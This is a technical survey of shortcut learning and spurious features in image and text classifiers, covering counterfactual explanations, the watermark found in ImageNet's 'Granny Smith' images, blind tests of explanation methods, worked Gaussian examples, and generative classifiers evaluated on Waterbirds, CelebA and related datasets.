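$$\max_x\; \log p(k \mid x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Big( \sum_i |x_i - x_{0,i}|^{1.5} \Big)^{1/1.5} \le \varepsilon$$

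The exponent controls how widely the change spreads. With the usual exponent of 2, the best small change to each pixel is proportional to its gradient, and this tends to alter the background too. With 1.5, the best change is proportional to the square of the gradient, so a pixel with ten times the gradient changes a hundred times as much, unless it reaches the limit of the brightness range. An exponent of 1 concentrated the change so much that it produced isolated pixels in unnatural colours.

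Boreiko and colleagues used a robust network, but 18 machine-learning researchers judged that only 63% of the results introduced meaningful features of the target class. Some target classes differed too much from the original photograph to be reached within the distance limit.

The method exposed a watermark. When Boreiko and colleagues changed other pictures towards "Granny Smith", a variety of apple, marks resembling text kept appearing. They inspected the 1,300 training photographs of the class and found watermarks on 90, including 53 from the agency iStockphoto. They then added an imitation of the iStockphoto watermark to test photographs:

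| Network | Accuracy, before and after | Precision for "Granny Smith", before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.5%, 50.4% | 61.1%, 43.8% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.0%, 62.3% | 90.3%, 53.2% |
| Noisy Student EfficientNet-B7 | 86.6%, 84.1% | 90.3%, 68.3% |

Precision is the share of pictures labelled "Granny Smith" that show one. The watermark lowered accuracy generally, partly because its lines resemble bows and safety pins, so the extra pictures wrongly labelled "Granny Smith" are more specific evidence than the drop in accuracy. There were few of these. The percentages fit a test set with 30 Granny Smith photographs, in which case the ordinary ResNet-50's false positives rose from 3 to 22. The networks respond to the watermark, but it rarely changes a label to "Granny Smith".

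In another case, changing a picture of a coral reef towards "tiger shark" added a shark, but changing it towards "white shark" added a grid. Many training photographs of white sharks show the bars of a diver's cage. Boreiko and colleagues confirmed this by looking at the training photographs. They had tested the watermark by adding it to other pictures, but they did not do the same with cages.

Changing the same reef photograph toward two different target classes leaves the reef, lighting and water nearly the same, so the difference between the results comes from the target class. Pictures generated from noise have no such baseline, so an arm beside a dumbbell might be there only because the procedure had to fill the space with something.

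A counterfactual image is already an intervention, since someone changed the pixels and the output changed, but it is unclear which part of the change mattered. The grid may have raised the probability of "white shark", or faint changes elsewhere may have. Adding a watermark by hand removes this ambiguity because it changes nothing else.

One counterfactual also shows only one way to reach the new class. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends making several counterfactuals for each photograph, ideally each changing a single concept, so that together they cover everything the classifier uses.

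### Counterfactuals for ordinary networks

In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) extended the method to ordinary classifiers. They add noise to the photograph up to the halfway point of a diffusion process, then remove it with a diffusion model trained without labels. At each denoising step, one gradient raises the probability of the target class and another keeps the result close to the original. The classifier receives a denoised estimate of the picture.

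This alone didn't work with an ordinary network, because the network reached high confidence after almost invisible changes. Augustin and colleagues therefore use the gradient of a separate robust network. If the angle between it and the ordinary network's gradient exceeds a fixed limit, they rotate it towards the ordinary network's gradient until the angle is within the limit. When the limit is below 90 degrees, a small enough step in the resulting direction still raises the ordinary network's probability for the target class. Most of the pictures became realistic members of that class.

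The drawback is that a visible feature may now come from the robust network. If the two gradients are at right angles and the limit is 30 degrees, a quarter of the squared length of the combined direction comes from the robust network, and that quarter may contain most of what people can see. Swapping only the ordinary network would help separate the two networks' contributions.

A follow-up, *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023), also generated images on which two classifiers disagree as much as possible. These images revealed systematic errors in CLIP when it classifies images by matching them to class names. Generating them requires a second classifier but no prior suspicion about a particular feature.

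### A blind test

All these searches report the spurious features they found, but nobody has a complete list of ImageNet's spurious features, so nobody knows how many they missed. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, could count misses because they planted the shortcuts themselves. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, j. They then measured reliance directly:

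$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\text{label is } j \text{ after adding the signal} \mid \text{label was not } j \text{ before}\big)$$

Networks with a score above 0.85 counted as spurious, and those below 0.1 for every signal and class counted as normal.

Gradient maps highlighted the tag when it was present, for both spurious and normal networks. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag, using a similarity measure on which two unrelated photographs score almost zero. For the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.65 for spurious networks and 0.56 for normal ones. For the dogs, it was slightly higher for normal networks (0.76) than for spurious ones (0.71). The maps were least useful for the blurred background.

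Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some received a warning about possible spurious signals, and others did not. The explanations were SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image; TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user specifies; and a list of influential training images. The medians were:

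| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group that received a warning clearly rejected the spurious network. Among people who weren't warned, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the spurious network's rating from 4 to 3, so the explanations were of some use. But one point is a small difference in this table, where people who received a warning but no explanation rated the spurious network a point higher than the normal one.

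Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations may contain information people can't see. They trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks on simple drawn shapes. They then trained another classifier to tell the two kinds apart from their explanations, using 70 networks of each kind for training and the rest for testing. On one set of shapes, it classified at least 98% of integrated gradients maps correctly for each of three planted signals. It was about as accurate on images that lacked the signal and came from classes unrelated to it. On a simpler set of shapes, its overall accuracy was between 72% and 83%.

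### What each viewer knew

Cardozo and colleagues trained their classifier on 140 labelled examples of what a spurious or normal network's explanations look like, all for the same signal, but an auditor with one suspect network has no such examples. The experiment therefore shows that the maps contain traces of the shortcut, but not that anyone could recognise those traces without knowing the shortcut in advance.

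Singla and Feizi's workers didn't know which shortcuts to expect either, but they had an easier task than the participants in the blind test, who had to judge a whole network. The workers knew what the class meant and only had to decide whether one highlighted feature was part of it. The procedure had already isolated that feature and selected the images in which it was strongest.

| Finding or test | What the viewer knew beforehand | Evidence of reliance |
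|---|---|---|
| Arms on dumbbells | What a dumbbell is | None |
| Glasses with plates | What a plate is | None |
| Salient ImageNet | The class, and which feature to judge | Noise on the feature |
| Spurious Features Everywhere | The class, and which direction to judge | Photographs without the object, and SpuFix |
| Watermark on Granny Smiths | The original photograph and the target class | Watermark added to test photographs |
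| Blind test, no warning | The task, but not the signal | Signal added before the test began |

The successful searches thus required people to know the class but not the shortcut. This works only for features that people can see and recognise as foreign to the class. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss signals without a location in the image, such as a person's gender or race. A blurred background or a trace of JPEG compression is at least as hard to spot. Searching with a robust network can also miss fine patterns that an ordinary network relies on but the robust one doesn't respond to.

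Testing a suspected feature by adding it can give a different result from removing it. If a network labels a picture "hummingbird" whenever it contains a bird or a feeder, erasing the feeder from a photograph of a hummingbird doesn't change the label, but adding a feeder to a photograph of an empty garden makes the network label it "hummingbird". If a network requires both a bird and water for "drake", erasing the water removes the label, but water alone never produces it. Adding noise to the feature can therefore reveal the reliance on water but not on the feeder, while photographs that show the feature without the object would reveal only the reliance on the feeder. For the plates, a full test would both erase wine glasses from photographs of plates and paste them into photographs without plates, with an unrelated object of similar size as a control.

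## Whether the learned distribution predicts failures on new data

To predict a classifier's accuracy on new data, we need to know how strongly it relies on each feature and how those features will change. Even an exact model of the training data has no information about how they will change. An example with two features shows how much samples, gradients and ordinary test accuracy can each contribute to the prediction.

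### A true feature and a more consistent spurious one

Let the label be +1 or −1 with equal chance. The true feature t is the label plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The spurious feature s is the label plus independent noise of standard deviation 0.5. For a bell curve centred at ±1 with variance v, the log-odds are 2/v times the observed value, so the ideal classifier's log-odds for +1 are

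$$2t + 8s$$

For examples of class +1, these average 10 with a standard deviation of √(4 + 16), or 4.47, so they have the right sign 98.7% of the time. If the correlation reverses in new data, so that s is minus the label plus noise, the average becomes 2 − 8 = −6 and accuracy falls to 9.0%. A classifier that uses only t scores 84.1% in both cases.

Any classifier with log-odds at + bs has an accuracy of

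$$\Phi\!\left( \frac{a + b}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2/4}} \right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z. Reversing s changes a + b to a − b.

| Log-odds | Data like the training data | s reversed | t reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2t + 8s | 98.7% | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| 2t + 3s | 97.7% | 34.5% | 65.5% |
| 8s | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| 2t | 84.1% | 84.1% | 15.9% |

The classifiers 2t + 3s and 8s have the same ordinary accuracy, but after s reverses, 2t + 3s is right 34.5% of the time and 8s only 2.3%. We can predict this difference from their weights but not from an ordinary test set. However, the weights don't show which correlation will reverse. The ideal classifier fails badly if s reverses but loses little accuracy if t does. We called s "spurious" only because we decided in advance what the label means.

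### Samples and gradients as evidence of reliance

If we draw samples of class +1 from the exact distribution, both t and s scatter around 1. A viewer can see that both features are associated with the class, but not that the log-odds depend four times as strongly on s. The class-probability gradient is (1 − p)(2, 8), where p is the probability of +1, so its s entry is four times its t entry at every input.

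The spread of the samples contains this information because, with independent noise, each weight is proportional to one over the variance. Extracting it requires measuring the spread over many samples and knowing that the noise is independent. Climbing the class density without noise always ends at t = 1 and s = 1, which leaves no spread to measure.

For linear models there is a simple way to convert one kind of evidence into the other. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes a proposal by Haufe and colleagues (2014) to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the features. The result is each feature's covariance with the classifier's output:

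$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 12 \\ 12 \end{pmatrix}$$

The unequal weights become equal covariances, in line with the equal means of the samples.

A classifier sometimes needs a feature that has no association with the class. In an example from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), one input is a signal plus a disturbance and another is the disturbance alone. Subtracting the second input from the first, with weights of 1 and −1, recovers the signal exactly. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives a medical example, in which a model diagnoses a disease more accurately by subtracting the normal level of a blood marker for the patient's sex. Sick and healthy patients would include the same mix of sexes, and the normal level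 would have zero covariance with the output despite its nonzero weight in the model.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) criticizes gradient-based methods for highlighting such features, which are unrelated to the target. But highlighting them is useful for predicting failures. If an instrument is recalibrated so that the disturbances in the two inputs no longer match, subtraction no longer cancels them, and only the gradient would have revealed this risk in advance.

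One weakness of gradients is that they depend on the units of the input. If we record s in numbers ten times as large, its weight drops from 8 to 0.8, below the weight of t, even though the classifier's decisions don't change. Multiplying the gradient by the expected change in the input removes this dependence. Reversing s changes it by −2 on average for class +1, so the mean log-odds change by 8 × (−2) = −16, from 10 to −6. This calculation is exact because the classifier is linear. In a deep network, it may be inaccurate because the gradient can change a good deal between the old input and the new one.

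The training data can also fail to determine how a classifier divides weight between two features. Suppose t and s both equal the label exactly in every training example. Then 10t, 5t + 5s and 10s give identical outputs throughout training. If s reverses in new data, 10t is always right, 5t + 5s is always undecided and 10s is always wrong. No distribution fitted to the training data can distinguish them. A trained network's gradient can show which solution it reached, but the architecture, the starting weights or a penalty determined that solution. Weight decay, for instance, favours 5t + 5s.

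### Why cross-entropy settles for a shortcut

The ideal classifier in the example uses the spurious feature s because it carries extra information. Networks also learn shortcuts that the ideal classifier would ignore. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with inputs of 300 numbers. The first number equalled the label, the second was a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time, multiplied by ten, and the other 298 were noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples reached 100% training accuracy, but its accuracy stayed below 40% on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The first number alone would have given 100% on both.

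Under cross-entropy training, an example that the shortcut already fits does little to increase the weight of the perfect feature. If the log-odds favour the example's correct label by m, the slope of its loss with respect to m has magnitude 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is 0.5 at m = 0 and 0.0067 at m = 5. An example for which the shortcut supplies log-odds of 5 therefore increases that feature's weight about 1/75 as much as it did at the start of training.

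*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a version of this for a simplified model of very wide networks, in which strengthening one feature reduces the network's final response to another. In a demonstration with two-dimensional points, shifting the classes slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, was enough to make a network ignore one of two useful features. Longer training, weight decay and dropout didn't help, but a penalty on the squared logits did.

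That still leaves the examples that contradict the shortcut. A linear model that can fit all its training data tends towards the smallest weights, by sum of squares, that give every example a margin of at least 1, where the margin is m in the paragraph above. Take a variant of the experiment by Puli and colleagues with 1,000 noise numbers and ten exceptions to the shortcut. Relying on the perfect feature requires a weight of 1, so the sum of squares is 1. A weight of 0.2 on the shortcut instead costs only 0.04 and gives margins of 2 on the ordinary examples and −2 on the exceptions. Raising one exception from −2 to 1 through its noise costs about 9/1,000, so all ten cost 0.09. The total of 0.13 is far below 1, and memorising the exceptions wins. (The noise weights disturb the other examples by about 0.3, which a margin of 2 can usually absorb.)

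Puli and colleagues proved that this preference occurs whenever the exceptions are rare enough, the noise has enough dimensions and the shortcut is strong enough. It can occur even with fewer weights than training examples. They also proposed losses that rise again once a margin becomes too large, which pushes all margins towards the same value. In their linear problem, when there are fewer weights than examples, only the perfect feature can give every example the same margin. Shortcut learning of this kind therefore comes from the usual loss, not from discriminative training in general.

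### Classifiers that model the whole input

A generative classifier learns p(x | c) and chooses the class with the largest p(x | c) p(c). *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* tests this approach with diffusion models for images and a language model for text. To classify an image, the diffusion classifier adds noise and runs the denoiser once with each class label. It repeats this with many noise patterns and picks the label with the smallest average denoising error.

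Training a model to represent the whole input keeps pushing it to learn the true feature. A denoiser that has learned the background of a bird photograph still makes errors on the bird, and these errors add to the loss even when the label is obvious. Measurements on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, fit this explanation. With cross-entropy, the loss gradient with respect to the weights quickly vanished for the majority of examples and later shrank for the minority too. In the generative model, the gradient was similar for both groups and rose slightly over training.

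The main comparison used five collections. In Waterbirds, the background usually matches the kind of bird. CelebA contains portraits labelled by whether the hair is blond, with very few blond men. Camelyon has tissue slides from three hospitals for training and a fourth for testing, and FMoW has satellite images from different regions and years. "Shifted" below means accuracy on the new hospital for Camelyon and on the worst-scoring group for the others. The middle column takes the best of three methods designed to counter shortcuts:

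| Collection | Cross-entropy, ordinary / shifted | Best corrective method, shifted | Generative, ordinary / shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% / 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% / 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% / 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% / 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% / 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% / 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% / 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% / 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% / 53.3% | 58.1% | 79.8% / 61.4% |

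The generative classifier had the best shifted accuracy on all five collections, even though its training didn't specify which correlations to avoid. The reasons seem to differ between collections. On Waterbirds and FMoW, its ordinary accuracy was also higher, and its shifted accuracy was about what the trend among ordinary classifiers would predict from that, so it may just have been a better classifier. On CelebA and CivilComments, its shifted accuracy was above that trend, which is stronger evidence that it relied on different features. The improvement on CivilComments came with a drop of almost 11 points in ordinary accuracy.

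The image models took codes from a pretrained autoencoder as input, which might have given them an unfair advantage. Replacing the autoencoder with a simple linear compression fitted to each dataset lowered accuracy on shifted data from 79.4% to 61.7% on Waterbirds, which was still nearly twice the best rival's. On Camelyon, it raised accuracy from 90.8% to 93.8%. Larger ordinary networks didn't close the gap on Waterbirds.

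### When the advantage disappears

A perfect generative classifier for t and s would compute 2t + 8s, like any other ideal classifier, and score 9.0% after s reversed. Modelling the whole input can help a network learn a neglected feature, but it can't make the more consistent feature less predictive of the training labels.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* finds the same limit in a linear experiment. The true feature was the label plus noise of standard deviation σ, a spurious feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and another 1,024 features were noise. The generative method fitted a Gaussian to each class, with the same covariance for both, and the discriminative method was logistic regression. At σ = 0.15, the two methods had similar accuracy on ordinary data, but the generative method put almost no weight on the spurious feature after 16 examples, while logistic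 regression needed thousands. At σ = 0.6, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data.

We can calculate why this happens with unlimited data. If we code the spurious feature as ±1, its mean within a class is 0.8 in size and its variance is 0.36, so it contributes 2 × 0.8/0.36 = 4.4 to the log-odds under a bell-curve model. The true feature contributes 2/σ² on average, which is 89 at σ = 0.15 but only 5.6 at σ = 0.6. When the two features disagree at σ = 0.6, the log-odds favour the correct label by an average of 1.1, with a standard deviation of 3.3. The classifier gets 63% of these examples right, compared with 95% for one that uses the true feature alone. The spurious feature should contribute only log 9, or 2.2, so modelling this two-valued feature with a bell curve doubles its influence. An inaccurate density can therefore make a classifier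 rely more on a shortcut.

Results on ImageNet are also mixed. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues turned a diffusion model trained on ImageNet into a classifier (*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*). On ordinary photographs, it was about as accurate as a ResNet-50, at 77.3% against 77.6%. On ImageNet-A it scored 19.6% and the ResNet-50 scored 0.0%, but ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. A vision transformer, which is a fairer comparison, scored 9.4%. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and places, the diffusion model scored 32.3% and the ResNet-50 scored 35.6%. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a different type of generator, which did better than ResNets on ImageNet-A but had no noticeable advantage on other shifts.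 In the same comparison, a diffusion classifier did very well on sketches.

*CNS-Bench* (2025) gradually adds snow or a cartoon style to generated pictures. On average, a diffusion classifier lost 10.6 percentage points of accuracy, while two discriminative transformers lost 7 and 5. Snow changes much of the image at once, rather than reversing a correlation between background and class as the hardest Waterbirds group does. A classifier that scores every part of the image may lose more accuracy from errors on parts that never appeared in snow in its training data.

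### The distribution inside an ordinary classifier

Reading an ordinary classifier's logits as log-densities doesn't change its predictions, so the implied generative classifier makes the same mistakes as the network. In principle this helps with diagnosis, because every failure must be reflected in the implied densities.

The samples, however, depend on any term added equally to both logits, which training leaves free. The logits t + 4s and −t − 4s give the ideal classifier for the two-feature data. Adding −t²/2 − 2s² to both turns them into the correct log-densities, and samples of class +1 centre on t = 1 and s = 1. Adding −t²/2 − s²/2 instead leaves every prediction unchanged but moves the centre to t = 1 and s = 4. People write this kind of uniform prior by hand for activation maximisation. It makes the spurious feature s four times as strong in the samples as in the data, and this factor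 happens to equal the classifier's reliance on s relative to t. Lee and colleagues warn about this kind of exaggeration. It misrepresents the training photographs, but it could still be a useful clue about the network.

A trace of p(x) probably doesn't protect the classifier either. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* compares three objectives for one language-model architecture on CivilComments:

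| Training objective | Ordinary accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| p(c given x) | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| p(x) and p(c given x) | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| p(x given c) | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The objectives in the last two rows describe the same joint distribution, apart from the class frequencies, so perfect models would make the same predictions, but the trained models made different ones. A network that predicts the label after the comment can learn to predict the words and then use a shortcut for the label, while a network that sees the label first has to learn how it affects every word. If a full objective for p(x) made no difference here, the faint distribution left by label training is unlikely to help. However, this is only one collection of text, and Chang Ortega and colleagues found that a density objective made image classifiers rely more on outlines.

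A classifier that relies on outlines isn't necessarily accurate on new data. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) cites a finding by Jaini and colleagues (2024) that training a classifier on noisy images could make it favour shape yet lower its accuracy on shifted data. According to earlier work cited in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, adversarial robustness, which produces the most recognisable gradients, doesn't carry over to ordinary distribution shifts either.

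The density might still flag inputs on which the classifier is likely to fail. After s reverses, a typical example of class +1 has t = 1 and s = −1. Under the exact training distribution, its density is about 14% of the density at t = 1 and s = 1, and roughly 13% of ordinary training examples have a density at least as low. The example looks like a plausible member of class −1 with a rather high t, so even a perfect density would give only a weak warning about it. A large batch of such examples would be easy to detect, though.

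### Camera and compression traces

Some shortcuts are invisible to a viewer. Stojnić and colleagues, who planted JPEG settings in ImageNet, also looked for natural correlations between subjects and cameras in about 40 million captioned photographs with camera data. Pictures of football had longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and pictures of birds and kitchens had different exposure times. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between class and JPEG settings was 0.047 in ImageNet and 0.067 in the larger version with about 21,000 classes. Networks trained on the larger version encoded the traces more strongly, and the traces interfered more with recognition.

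A network that learns one trace also becomes sensitive to others. When Stojnić and colleagues strengthened only the link between JPEG settings and class, a ResNet-50 also became better at encoding how much an image had been resized and the camera's manufacturer. Someone who checks only for the planted trace could therefore underestimate the network's sensitivity to traces.

Generated images can contain such traces. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on pictures of the ImageNet classes made by Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, and saved all of them with the same JPEG settings. A linear classifier could still identify the JPEG settings of test photographs from the network's features 29.9% of the time, compared with 37.3% for a network trained on real photographs and 16.7% for guessing. When they trained on real photographs after removing the correlation between settings and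 class, accuracy was close to chance. The generator had apparently reproduced traces associated with particular subjects.

Finding these traces in a picture requires a program trained to detect them. They are harder to detect in pictures generated from a classifier than in Stable Diffusion's, because the jitter and smoothing that make the classifier's pictures recognisable suppress fine patterns, while the network's pooling layers add fine patterns of their own. A simpler test is to recompress a real photograph and see how the class probabilities change. If recompression changes the pixels only slightly, the change in a class's probability is approximately the sum, over all pixels, of that probability's gradient times the change in the pixel.

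Reducing sensitivity to the traces often improved accuracy on new kinds of images. Training a ResNet-50 with extra colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur raised its accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%, and on paintings, toys and other renditions from 34.5% to 37.7%. These alterations also discourage reliance on colour and texture, so the gains may not come from reduced sensitivity to the camera traces. Stojnić and colleagues also targeted the traces more directly, with a single linear layer trained to hide the JPEG settings in an existing network's features. It helped most for the networks most sensitive to the traces and sometimes hurt less sensitive ones such as DINOv2. Sensitivity measured by altering photographs therefore roughly predicted which networks would improve on shifted data.

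### Testing a prediction from samples or gradients

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* reports a small audit in which its diffusion model generated a portrait from the same starting noise at several stages of training on CelebA. The last portrait showed a blond man. Blond men are rare in the data, so this suggests that the model had come to link hair colour and gender less closely. But classification accuracy had already reached 90% when the portraits still had obvious defects, so image quality was a poor guide to accuracy.

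It is easy to construct a generative classifier whose samples are no guide at all. Take any p(x | c), with equally common classes, and mix in the same unrelated density q(x) for every class:

$$\tilde p(x \mid c) = \lambda\, p(x \mid c) + (1 - \lambda)\, q(x)$$

The added term is equal for all classes, so it never changes which class is most probable. If λ = 0.01 and q is a distribution of static, 99 of every 100 samples are static, but the classifier's accuracy doesn't change on either old or new data.

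A feature's presence in generated samples shows that the model uses it for classification only if the feature differs between the samples of different classes. A watermark shared by every class would appear in the samples and have no effect on the label, so the same source goes too far in stating that generating a feature is enough. Even when a feature differs between classes, the size of the difference doesn't determine how much the model relies on it, as the two-feature example shows.

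A stricter test would fix the predictions before researchers see the shifted data. It would need many networks with similar ordinary accuracy but different reliance on a planted shortcut, including some with none. For each network, researchers could multiply the class-probability gradient by the planned change in the shortcut, and separately count how often the shortcut appears in generated images of each class. They would then reverse the shortcut and compare each predicted ranking of the networks with their measured accuracy. *CNS-Bench* notes that ordinary accuracy already predicts shifted accuracy well in many comparisons, so both predictors would have to do better than ordinary accuracy.

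Neuhaus and colleagues searched for bird feeders and similar features, which led to new photographs on which networks failed, but they used the networks' own mistakes to select those photographs. The clocks at ten past ten that Lee and colleagues generated allow a cleaner test that doesn't use the network to select pictures. One could photograph a few hundred clocks at that time and again at half past six, with the camera and background fixed, and check whether the network misses more of the second set.
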